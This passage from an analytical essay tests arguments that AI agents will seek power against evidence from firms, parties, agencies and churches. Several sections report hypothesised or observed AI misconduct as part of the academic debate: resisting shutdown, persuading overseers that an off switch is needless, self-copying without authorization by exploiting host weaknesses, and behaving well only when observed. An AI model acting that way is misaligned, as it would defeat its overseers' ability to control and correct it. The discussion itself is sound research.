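Each step needs evidence about the agent's other goals, and the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs evidence that the agent would pursue its goals even if that meant disempowering humanity. Thorstad doubts that ordinary flaws in an AI's goals would lead it to do this. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence charged with curing cancer quickly, and it rejected the idea on moral grounds. This is fairly weak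 evidence, because a model's answer in conversation may be a poor guide to what an agent does over a long task.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematics is stronger. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of distributing rewards among an agent's possible states, keeping options open is at least as good as shutting down. Roughly, this is because shutdown is a single state with no exit, while staying on leads to many states. Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown is still far from disempowering humanity. He proposes adding a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it, developers could easily keep them harmless by providing one. If they would stay out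 because the ways of counting sheep are so alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that training doesn't assign an AI's values at random. He gives the example that he would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to having the swapped values, because his upbringing didn't assign them at random. The objection also applies to Tarsney's random agents, and Tarsney concedes that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

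Organizations publicly pursue very different goals, so we can check whether they tend to seek power whatever their goals are. Those goals aren't random, though, because founders choose them and members revise them.

### How firms deal with dependence

The best-known theory that organizations seek power is resource dependence theory, set out in Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It starts from the fact that no organization produces everything it needs. A carmaker needs steel, credit, customers and permission to operate, and whoever controls one of these has power over it. That power is greater when the carmaker can't do without the resource and can't get it elsewhere. According to the theory, organizations try to reduce the power others have over them and to gain power over others.

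Pfeffer and Salancik proposed five ways for a firm to reduce its dependence on other organizations, and a review by Hillman, Withers and Collins thirty years later organizes the research around them. A firm can merge with the organization it depends on, form a joint venture or similar alliance, offer a board seat to someone from a bank or a major customer, lobby for favourable rules, or replace its chief executive, for instance with someone its creditors trust.

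These tactics would make sense for almost any organization. A hospital with a single supplier of oxygen has as much reason to worry as a carmaker with a single supplier of steel, although their goals are quite different. That is good evidence for Goal Realization. It is harder to show that dependence is why firms merge or lobby. General Motors bought full control of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, in 1926, and economists still disagree about whether it did so to escape dependence on a supplier. Resource dependence theory is also difficult to refute, because it can explain almost any merger afterwards. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer himself for the worry that the theory is little more than an "appealing metaphor".

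The tactics also have drawbacks and can't be ranked on a single scale of power. A merger gives a firm control of its supplier but ties up capital that it might need elsewhere. A joint venture takes less capital, but the firm has to share decisions with its partner. Putting a banker on the board may secure credit but also give the bank a say in how the firm spends it. Which tactic leaves the firm most powerful depends on its goal, much as in Tarsney's proof.

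### Parties and agencies that turn power down

In *Policy, Office, or Votes?* (1999), a collection of studies of Western European parties, the political scientists Wolfgang Müller and Kaare Strøm examine how party leaders, who want votes, government posts and the policies they believe in, often have to give up some of one to get another. Votes are the clearest instrumental goal, because a party can do very little with them except win office or influence policy. Office can be a reward in itself as well as a means of passing laws.

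Knowing that political parties seek power is not enough to predict whether one will take office, because parties can pursue different forms of power. Britain's Liberal Democrats, who had campaigned against university tuition fees, entered a coalition government in 2010 that then raised them. They got ministers and some of their policies, but fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. In 2015 the Danish People's Party, which had just become the largest party on the Danish right, stayed out of government and tried to shape policy from parliament. Its vote still collapsed in 2019.

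The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that heads of government agencies often care more about autonomy than about the size of their budgets, which economists have often modelled officials as trying to maximize. By autonomy he meant having a distinct task that no rival shares and that few outsiders interfere with. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI resisted taking on drug enforcement, which would have brought more staff and money but also exposed agents to bribes and put the Bureau's reputation at risk. Wilson advised agencies that want autonomy to avoid tasks far from their core mission and to be wary of joint ventures, which, according to resource dependence theory, can make a firm more secure.

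Autonomy is a form of power in the sense used here, so the FBI's refusal to take on drug work doesn't show that it was indifferent to power. The refusal is evidence against the idea that agencies take whatever resources they can get. It is uncertain how far this generalizes, because Hoover's FBI was popular and well funded and could refuse safely. An agency that feared abolition might have gladly accepted the work.

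### Which of the three claims organizations support

Evidence from organizations supports Thorstad's Goal Realization claim more clearly than it supports the others. Money, reliable supplies, votes and freedom from interference are useful to organizations with very different goals.

The behavior of organizations partly supports Goal Pursuit. Firms, parties and agencies commonly pursue some kind of power, but they choose different kinds and will give up one to keep another. Their conduct also doesn't show whether they seek power as a means to other goals, since an organization may come to treat its own survival as its purpose. And seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. A party can raise its share of the vote only by reducing its rivals' share, but an agency that turns down a task leaves it for others.

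Organizations provide very little support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Hardly any have tried to gain permanent control over everyone else, and those that came closest don't clearly support convergence. The Nazi Party made itself the only legal party in Germany within six months of Hitler becoming chancellor, but it had wanted a dictatorship all along, so it was not seeking domination as a means to a more modest goal. Canada's Progressive Conservatives won 211 of 282 seats in 1984 and left office after losing the 1993 election, but they faced courts, provinces and rival parties throughout and never had a realistic chance of ruling permanently. Tarsney's result is most informative about agents that have such a chance, which very few organizations ever have.

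## How selection favours organizations that survive and grow

The trustees in the bequest example wait because they have thought about what they may want next year. Selection among organizations can produce similar behaviour without anyone planning ahead. If firms that reinvest their profits fail less often than firms that pay them out, most surviving firms will eventually be firms that reinvest, whatever their owners intended.

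### Success without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian set out this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), when economists were arguing about whether firms maximize profits. Alchian thought that managers could not aim at maximum profit under uncertainty, because every decision has a range of possible results and they learn only afterwards which one they get. He thought this was only a minor problem for economics, because firms that make a profit stay in business and those that keep making losses disappear, whether the profit came from skill or luck.

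Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be without knowing anything about the drivers' plans. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some stranded drivers will set off again, and the traffic pattern will change even though no driver has changed route.

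In Alchian's account, imitation takes the place of heredity. Managers copy what successful firms seem to do, often without knowing which practices made those firms successful. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), found heredity inside the firm in its routines, the regular ways it sets prices, orders stock, hires people and decides how much to invest. A buyer who joins a supermarket chain learns from colleagues how the chain deals with suppliers and later teaches her successor, so the routine continues after they have all left.

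In Nelson and Winter's models, profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones contract, and some of a firm's routines determine how much new capacity it adds. Growth therefore copies routines roughly as reproduction copies genes. A chain that opens its two-hundredth shop makes another copy of its way of running shops, while an equally well-run grocer that never expands keeps its methods in one building. So a routine of reinvesting profits can spread a firm's other routines along with itself.

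### A hundred firms over ten years

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, fifty reinvest their profits, perhaps because their founders dislike paying tax on dividends, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year. The other fifty pay out their profits, so they have smaller reserves and each has a 10% chance of failing in any year. After ten years, we should expect about 50 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30 reinvesting firms and 50 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 17 of the others to remain. Reinvesting firms would then make up about 63% of the survivors, even though no firm had changed its policy or tried to outlast the others.

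What happens later depends on where new firms come from.

| New firms | Reinvesting share after ten years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Approaches 100% as the industry dies out |
| Five of each type every year | 58% | 67% |
| A copy of a random survivor replaces each failure | 63% | Approaches 100% |

If five new firms of each type start every year, the number of each type levels off when as many fail as start. This happens at 100 reinvesting firms, of which 5% fail each year, and 50 other firms, of which 10% fail. Reinvesting firms then make up two thirds of the industry and never exceed that share, because founders who don't know the industry's history keep starting firms of both types. Selection has made reinvestment more common without bringing it to fixation, the biological term for a trait spreading to every member of a population. If new founders instead copy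 surviving firms, the share of reinvesting firms keeps rising and passes 90% after 41 years.

Counting firms also understates the effect if the reinvesting ones grow. If all firms start at the same size, and each reinvesting firm adds 3% to its workforce every year while the others stay the same size, the reinvesting firms will employ 70% of the industry's workers after ten years. An observer who saw expanding firms dominate the industry might well infer that its managers were eager to expand their firms.

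The example assumes that reinvestment makes firms safer. Firms can also reinvest in expansions that ruin them, and selection would then favour firms that paid out their profits.

### Reliable organizations

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that most organizations find it too hard to adapt to their surroundings, contrary to what many sociologists had assumed. Organizations have money tied up in equipment, departments that defend their share of the budget, and customers who expect them to carry on as before. When conditions change, much of the adjustment therefore comes from some organizations failing and others taking their place.

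*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) argues that selection makes organizations rigid. Customers, lenders and staff prefer an organization that delivers the same quality each time and can explain its decisions. To do that, it has to reproduce its structure every day through standard procedures, which also make it hard to change. Selection for reliability therefore favours organizations that resist reform, even when reform might save them.

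Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested part of this in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), using records of about a thousand Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. Major changes raised a newspaper's risk of failing, and the increase was larger for older papers. The finding fits the theory, although newspapers already in trouble may also be more likely to make major changes.

An organization that keeps running by following standard procedures pursues its survival in at least a weak sense, since those procedures include paying creditors and replacing staff who leave. But the same routines can prevent it from growing. Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, had a prototype of a high-quality digital camera by 1992. Its managers were used to selling cameras cheaply and profiting from film, so they were slow to back a camera that used none. Routines that had worked for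 decades kept Polaroid out of the market that replaced its own, and the company went bankrupt in 2001.

### Why strict churches grow

In the second half of the twentieth century, the Jehovah's Witnesses, the Mormons and the Assemblies of God grew quickly in the United States, while more permissive churches such as the Episcopalians shrank. The growing churches asked more of their members, which is odd if people choose a church as they choose a shop. The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994).

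Members of a congregation together produce much of what it offers. Singing, fellowship and help in hard times are better when everyone joins in, but someone who attends twice a year can share in them while contributing little. Bans on alcohol or dancing, or rules about dress, discourage half-hearted people from belonging. They also make outside pastimes harder to enjoy, so those who stay spend more time at church. The average member then contributes more, and the church has more to offer recruits. Iannaccone added that a church can be too strict and drive away more people than it gains.

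He compared scholars' ratings of how strict American denominations were with surveys of their members. Members of stricter churches attended more often, gave a larger share of their incomes despite being poorer on average, and took less part in secular organizations. If he is right, strictness can spread without anyone adopting it to achieve growth. An elder may forbid dancing because he thinks it is a sin, and the ban may help his church grow even though he never considered that effect.

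The sociologist Gerald Marwell replied in 1996 with a comment called *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. Attendance and donations show how committed members are, but a church with committed members may still be shrinking. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde offered a rival explanation of the growth in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (2001). They found that women in conservative Protestant churches had more children than women in mainline churches, and had them earlier. This accounted for about three quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative churches among Americans born in the first seven decades of the twentieth century.

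On that account, conservative churches still gained on the others, but mostly through large families, and whatever kept families large contributed more to that gain than screening out half-hearted members did. The Shakers, an American sect that demanded celibacy, were stricter than almost any other group and dwindled to a handful of people. Strictness doesn't guarantee growth today either, as the Southern Baptist Convention has been losing members since 2006. The churches are a reasonable example of growth that nobody planned, but they are weak evidence about which trait selection favoured.

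### Poor copying and small survivors

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized Alchian's approach in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). A firm has nothing like a genetic constitution, so its directors can change its character quickly. In the figures above, selection raises the reinvesting share from 50% to 51.4% of survivors in the first year. If 2.6% of the surviving reinvestors switched to paying out their profits that year, they would cancel that gain. But firms that pay out their profits may also copy the reinvestors, which would spread reinvestment faster than failures alone would.

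Penrose also asked where the competition comes from. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed. Firms don't breed, and new ones enter an industry because people want to make money. This is a problem for anyone who uses selection to show that organizations seek power without evolved psychology, because the competition that drives selection may itself come from human motives. Alchian answered in 1953 that his argument did not depend on the comparison with biology. That seems right for his aim of predicting how industries respond to change, but it helps the argument about AI less, because the source of the competition is part of that dispute.

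Even strong selection for survival need not favour power. By the early 1980s, for example, a few huge companies made most of the beer in the United States, but hundreds of small breweries then appeared. Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan's *Why the Microbrewery Movement?* (2000) argues that the dominance of the large companies had left room for small ones, because some drinkers wanted beer from a small local maker and distrusted imitations from a large one. A brewery with such customers could lose them by growing.

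### Selection among AI systems

Poor copying is less of a problem for software, since a computer can duplicate a program exactly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and that the most influential ones will probably be selfish. He calls something selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A liver fluke that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat the ant, is selfish in this sense.

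Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He points out that the resemblance doesn't require reproduction, since an AI agent can imitate another, and developers who train a new system from scratch still reuse old designs and data. The same reasoning applies to firms that copy a rival's routines, so Penrose's objection weakens the case for selection among organizations but doesn't refute it.

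We cannot tell from the conditions for selection which traits will win, so Hendrycks needs a further argument that selection favours selfishness. He imagines companies that give their agents goals and limits, some of which replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser rule have more options and will generally do better, so rival companies copy the rule or lose business. Agents that gain influence over their overseers, or persuade them that an off switch is a needless risk, will do better still.

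But extra options help only if using them is profitable. An agent that breaks the law for its owner may cost the owner more in fines and lost customers than it earns, in which case nobody would copy it. Hendrycks's argument depends on selectors rewarding results and seldom finding out how an agent got them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that it matters who does the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are still domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build on and release. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of selection broad enough to cover breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality,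 just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich use older technologies to test the idea that competition erodes safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly through better engineering and regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The two writers concede that AI may be harder to steer. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might melt down, but a general-purpose system could fail in countless ways, and its makers often can't explain what it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use also exposes a system to more testing, and that breeders worked successfully for millennia without understanding genetics.

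### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, also separates breeding from blind selection. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without human control. Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a sealed-off example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody had designed the programs to exploit one another.

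The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* finds the breeder scenario much less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. It argues that farmers mostly bred for traits, such as milk or grain yield, that did not affect the farmers' ability to control reproduction. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive its breeder or escape. Imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

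In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that for decades programmers have selected chess computers for ability, and the machines are no harder to control. This is a weak precedent, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while customers want AI agents that can use computers, spend money and write code. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry's case is stronger here, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents produce offspring.

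Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal breeding. A company may select a system for docility, then a platform may select it for holding users' attention and a criminal may select it for attack. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of growers shaped crops with no common plan. Because the people selecting have different aims, he doesn't expect AI systems to converge on a single selfish type. When a product does harm, as cigarettes designed to be addictive do, he attributes the harm to people who wanted the profit.

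In their published reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but they say it would allow an ecosystem to start. They also warn that breeders can judge complex systems only by outward behaviour, which may hide rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk and points out that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour. The two sides dispute whether an AI system might behave well while observed and plan to act differently when unobserved, which dogs rarely do.

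Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines measurable signs that a deployed system has become able to evolve.

### Which scenario firms resemble

Some organizations are under the control of a body that decides which new ones are created and what traits they inherit, much as a breeder does with animals. McDonald's, for example, decides who may open a restaurant in its name and tells the owner how to run it. A legislature that creates and abolishes agencies has similar powers, although it may use them rarely.

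Companies in general have no such breeder. Customers, lenders, investors and regulators all affect which firms last, and each chooses for reasons of its own. Boudry could describe this as many breeders, and Müller and colleagues could call it an ecology, but the word matters less than whether the people who select can see a trait and have reason to punish it. Air passengers notice crashes and fear them, which helps to explain why competition made flying safer. Diners choose a restaurant for its food and prices, and few know or care how its owner lobbies on the minimum wage. Competition for diners will therefore do little to eliminate such lobbying, and will favour it if it lowers costs.

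Firms can also change the conditions under which they survive. Penrose expected firms to adapt their surroundings to their own purposes as readily as they adapted themselves. A steelmaker that wins a tariff on foreign steel, for example, no longer has to be as efficient as its foreign rivals. Selection can then favour power directly, because influence over the rules helps a firm survive, but only where governments can be swayed.

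AI developers choose which traits to favour in their systems, as breeders do with animals, but they are also firms subject to selection themselves. A dog breeder who insists on gentle animals risks little, because most buyers want gentle dogs. A developer that spends longer on safety tests may lose customers to one that releases sooner, and if it closes, its standards disappear too. Hendrycks expects this pressure to outweigh developers' caution. The airlines are evidence that it need not, provided that customers or regulators can tell a safe product from an unsafe one before the careful company goes out of business.

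## What the growth and failure of firms reveal

Selection requires firms to differ in some way, such as in how much profit they reinvest. But identical firms can end up with very different sizes through luck alone. It is therefore risky to infer that a company with a million employees wanted to grow more than its rivals did.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected proportional growth rate does not depend on its size. The simplest version of Gibrat's law is

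S(t + 1) = S(t)(1 + e)

where S(t) is the firm's size in year t and e is a random growth rate. Every firm draws a new e each year from the same distribution. A bakery with ten employees and a carmaker with 100,000 therefore have the same chance of growing by 20%, although that means two more people for the bakery and 20,000 for the carmaker.

After many years, a firm's size is its starting size multiplied by a long series of random factors. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the firm's size is a sum of many random amounts, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. Firm sizes therefore follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large firms. About as many firms are five times the median size as are one fifth of it. If the median is 100 employees, the larger firms have 500, or 400 above the median, and the smaller ones have 20, or only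 80 below it.

Suppose 1,000 firms start with 100 employees each, and none tries harder to grow than the others. Each year, every firm has an even chance of growing or shrinking by 20%. After 20 years, the median firm has had ten good years and ten bad ones and employs about 66 people. It has shrunk because a 20% gain does not make up for a 20% loss (100 becomes 120, then 96). The firm at the 99th percentile has had 15 good years and employs about 505 people, roughly eight times as many as the median firm. Only a quarter of the firms are larger than when they started, and the top 2% employ about 13% of all the workers.

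Now suppose they all start trying hard, and this makes each firm 5% larger every year than it would otherwise have been. After 20 years every firm is about 2.7 times as large as in the first version, but the ratio between the 99th percentile and the median is unchanged. If the firms compete for a fixed number of customers, their efforts may cancel out completely, leaving the sizes the same as if nobody had tried. An economist who saw only the sizes could not tell these industries apart.

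### Millions of small firms and a few giants

Real firm sizes are very skewed. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used census data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997. More than half of those with any employees had fewer than five. Adding up his size classes from the top gives the number of firms above various thresholds:

| Employees | Firms at least this large |
|---|---|
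| 14 | 841,288 |
| 122 | 75,824 |
| 1,094 | 7,408 |
| 9,842 | 842 |
| 88,574 | 54 |

Each threshold is about nine times the one before, and the number of firms falls by a factor of roughly nine to eleven at each step except the last. This is close to Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Axtell thought a lognormal distribution could not fit the data, because the number of firms in the census kept rising as firm size fell.

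Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) disagree in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*. Using confidential census records of nearly every private American employer outside farming, they found that a lognormal distribution fits better than the family of curves that includes Zipf's law, even among very large firms. A mixture of the two fits better still. They also criticize the earlier method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data, because a lognormal distribution can look almost straight on a logarithmic plot.

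The dispute matters to economists who want to know whether trouble at a few giant companies can shake a whole economy. It matters much less to the question of power-seeking, because random growth can produce either shape, depending on what else a model assumes about how firms start and close. Zipf's law also describes city sizes and how often words occur in print, as Axtell points out, so the fact that firm sizes follow it doesn't show that the largest firms outmanoeuvred the others. *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions* calibrates a growth model to American and Finnish firms, and the model also applies to cities.

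### Where Gibrat's law fails

Researchers testing whether growth depends on size must decide how to count firms that close. If one ten-person workshop grows to fourteen employees and another shuts down, the survivor has grown by 40%, but the pair has shrunk by 30%. A study that follows only survivors can therefore make small firms appear to grow much faster than they do.

Mansfield (1961), in *Entry, Gibrat's Law, Innovation, and the Growth of Firms*, tested versions of Gibrat's law that included and excluded firms that closed, using American industries such as steel, oil refining and tyres. Small firms were more likely than large ones to disappear, and those that survived tended to grow faster and more erratically. Studies of the period up to the early 1950s had supported the law, but *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) found that large firms grew significantly faster than small ones over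 the following decade.

Later tests used larger samples and corrected for firms that closed. Evans's *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (1987) followed American manufacturers from 1976 to 1982 and found that, with this correction, growth still fell with both size and age. His second paper, *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (1987), covered all firms in 100 manufacturing industries and found that older firms grew more slowly and more steadily and were less likely to fail. Gibrat's law failed there too, though less badly among larger firms. The same year, Bronwyn Hall found that among listed American manufacturers the law held fairly well for larger companies and less well for smaller ones. Sutton's review of the field, *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997), treats it as well established that larger firms are more likely to survive and that, among survivors, smaller firms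 grow proportionally faster.

These patterns can arise without young firms having a stronger drive to grow. The economist Boyan Jovanovic suggested that founders do not know how efficient their firms are until they have run them for a while. Founders who find that their firms are efficient expand quickly, and those who find the opposite close. Both become less common as founders learn how efficient their firms are. Evans's finding about age fits this theory. A new restaurant may also need to grow early to stay open, because it has to fill its tables before it can pay its rent.

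The tests are more useful against a different idea, that having power makes it easier to gain more. If large firms could reliably use their money and influence to grow faster, percentage growth would rise with firm size. The 1965 study found that pattern, but most later studies found the opposite or no clear relation. Large firms may still use their power to keep what they have, which these tests would not detect.

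Even where average growth varies with size, most of the variation from firm to firm is hard to predict. According to Geroski's survey, *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice*, most studies suggest that firm size follows a random walk, in which past growth doesn't help to predict future growth. He finds this striking because most theories of the firm imply something else. But "random" here means only that economists can't predict the growth from their data. If a brewery doubles its sales because its owner spent years courting supermarkets, the growth will still appear in the data as a high value of e, the random term.

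Growth by pure chance is also too slow to explain some very large firms. Google, founded in 1998, had more than 10,000 employees by the end of 2006. In the coin-tossing industry, a firm that started with ten people would need 38 good years in a row to reach that size. Real growth rates vary much more than that, especially among small firms, but more careful models have the same problem. Luttmer (2008), in *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, found that in a model that obeys Gibrat's law and matches both the size distribution and the rate at which new firms appear, the median firm with over 10,000 employees would be about 750 years old. He gets more realistic ages by letting some firms start with better products or methods, grow very fast, and slow down as that advantage fades.

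In *Firm Sizes*, Axtell (2006) makes the related criticism that firms in the Kesten process, a standard model of random growth, fluctuate quite differently from real ones. A model can therefore match real firm sizes while getting their growth wrong. Something besides luck seems to have helped some firms grow, but on Luttmer's account it could as easily be a better product as a stronger wish to expand.

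### Owners who want a small firm

One way around this problem is to ask people what they want. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey of Americans who were starting a business. Most did not want it to become big, and most did not plan to develop a new product or enter a new market. They were opening law offices, plumbing firms, hair salons and restaurants, often in places that already had several.

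In the survey, founders could give up to two reasons for starting a business. Over half gave a reason such as being their own boss or having flexible hours. Only 34% mentioned income, and 41% said they had a good business idea or wanted to create a new product. Those who started for reasons other than innovation were less likely to say they wanted to grow, and their businesses were less likely to grow in the following years.

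Small firms that last also tend to grow little, if at all. In a Federal Reserve survey of firms with fewer than 20 employees, 21% had more staff in 2003 than three years earlier, while 66% had the same number. Among firms founded in 2004 that were still operating four years later, Hurst and Pugsley found that about 42% had added employees, but only 11% had added more than five.

This is good evidence against the claim that firms in general pursue growth. An owner who said in the survey that she wanted to stay small, and who still has three employees ten years later, probably got what she wanted. The evidence is weaker for the large firms that worry people most. Firms with fewer than 20 employees accounted for 90% of American employers in 2007 but only about 20% of employment. Large companies come disproportionately from the minority of founders who wanted to expand, and many are now run by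 managers with other aims.

A wish to remain small also doesn't imply indifference to power. Being one's own boss is a kind of autonomy, though the owner has it, not the firm. And a plumber who refuses to hire a fourth employee may still work every weekend to keep the business alive. So the survey weakens what the opening premise of the argument from organizations claims about growth, but barely affects what it claims about survival.

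### Crowded industries and failure

Organizational ecologists study populations of organizations much as biologists study populations of animals. One of their main findings is that a firm's prospects depend on density, the number of organizations of its kind. When a type of organization is new, banks hesitate to lend to it, recruits don't know what working there involves, and regulators may distrust it. The first credit unions, for example, had to explain what a credit union was. Each additional organization makes the type more familiar, which helps the others. Once the type is familiar, each additional organization mainly competes with the others, as credit unions do for members.

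Hannan and Carroll set out this theory of density dependence in *Dynamics of Organizational Populations* (1992). A common way to write the failure rate is

h(N) = exp(a − bN + cN²)

where N is the number of organizations and b and c are positive. Failure becomes less common as N rises to b/(2c) and more common after that. Foundings should follow the opposite pattern, rising at first and then falling. Hannan and Freeman found the predicted U-shape in the failure rates of American national labour unions from 1836 to 1985, and researchers have looked for it in newspapers, breweries and banks. Critics object that these studies usually infer legitimacy from the curve without measuring it, so something else that changed as the population grew could be responsible.

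If the theory is right, two equally determined unions can face quite different risks of failure because one was founded when there were ten other unions and the other when there were two hundred. A union's survival through the early decades may therefore be better evidence of how many other unions there were than of how hard it tried.

The effect of age on failure is harder to interpret. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described a "liability of newness", meaning that young organizations fail more often because they have yet to build skills and relationships. In West Germany, Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler later found that new firms had a fairly low risk of failure at first, while their starting capital lasted, and the highest risk a little later. Other researchers expect the risk to rise in old age, as firms accumulate rules or their markets change.

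Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, tested these ideas on more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. Companies were somewhat less likely to die in the first years after listing, but after that their risk of death hardly changed with age. Half of a typical group died within about a decade, whatever the industry.

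If companies steadily built up power that protected them, older ones should disappear less often, so the flat rate counts against that idea for listed companies. Even without such power, selection should make the rate fall with age, because risky firms disappear first. In the earlier example, where half the firms in an industry had a 5% annual risk of failure and half had 10%, the average risk would fall from 7.5% to 5.8% after thirty years, even though no firm had become safer. The flat rate suggests either that listed companies differ less in risk than the firms in that example, or that ageing makes them more fragile and offsets the effect of selection.

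"Death" covers very different events here. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, LinkedIn stopped being an independent company, but its website and most of its staff carried on. LinkedIn's board had approved the sale because the price was good for shareholders, whereas a company whose overriding aim was its own independence would have refused.

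The death rate cannot stay constant forever. With a half-life of exactly ten years, about one company in a thousand would last a century and one in a million would last two. Nishiyama Onsen Keiunkan, a Japanese inn that traces its founding to 705, would have had about a one in 2¹³⁰ chance of surviving this long, so firms like it must have faced much lower risks. Extrapolating from a somewhat higher death rate, Daepp and colleagues calculated that none of 100 million companies should reach 200 years, but they acknowledged that several in Japan and Europe have. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder reputedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

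### Telling striving from luck

Large differences in effort should show up to some extent in growth records. Suppose half the firms in the coin-tossing industry pursue growth, and that doing so raises their chance of a good year from 50% to 60%. After 20 years, about 86% of the firms with at least 15 good years will have pursued growth. But an economist who doesn't know which firms pursue growth has to infer it from their records. A firm that grew in at least seven of its first ten years has a 57% chance of growing in the next, compared with 52% for a firm that grew in three or fewer. A study of a few dozen firms could easily miss such a small difference.

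| Pattern | Luck alone | Some firms strive more, and it works | All firms strive, and rivals cancel it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few giants and many small firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past growth predicts later growth | No | Yes | No |
| Firms blocked from one way of growing try another | No | Yes, those that strive | Yes |

Persistent growth would point to some lasting advantage, but a firm with a popular product can have that advantage without caring about expansion. A lack of persistent growth would not show that firms are indifferent to expansion, because their efforts may cancel out. How firms respond to an obstacle is better evidence, since it can show that they are trying to expand even when none gains on the others.

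For most of the twentieth century, American law kept banks from opening branches in other states, but some found a way around it. Transamerica, a holding company that the banker A. P. Giannini founded in 1928, bought separate banks in several western states, and in 1956 Congress passed a law restricting such purchases. A company that grew only passively would have stayed within its state and grown more slowly. Transamerica's purchases are what one would expect of a company that was trying to expand, although they alone don't reveal how much of the ambition was Giannini's.

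## When survival replaces the original purpose

A bank can try to make a profit every year, so its purpose is never complete. A charity founded to defeat a disease may one day succeed, and what it does next is a better test of whether organizations pursue their own survival.

Sociologists call it goal displacement when a means to an organization's official purpose replaces that purpose. The means is often the organization's own survival, but it can be almost anything. A hospital might publish its surgical death rates to improve its care, then turn away the sickest patients to keep the rates low.

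Organizations change direction in other ways too. In goal succession, an organization that has achieved or abandoned its aim openly adopts a new one that its supporters think worthwhile. In mission creep, an organization gradually takes on tasks nobody planned at the start. American troops went to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries, and by the following summer they were hunting a militia leader. Some organizations still pursue their aim but fail at it, like a literacy charity whose pupils never learn to read.

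Succession and displacement are the hardest to tell apart. A charity that takes up a new disease looks much the same from outside whether its trustees care about the patients or about keeping the charity going. The best evidence of their motive is usually how they chose the disease.

### How a means becomes an end

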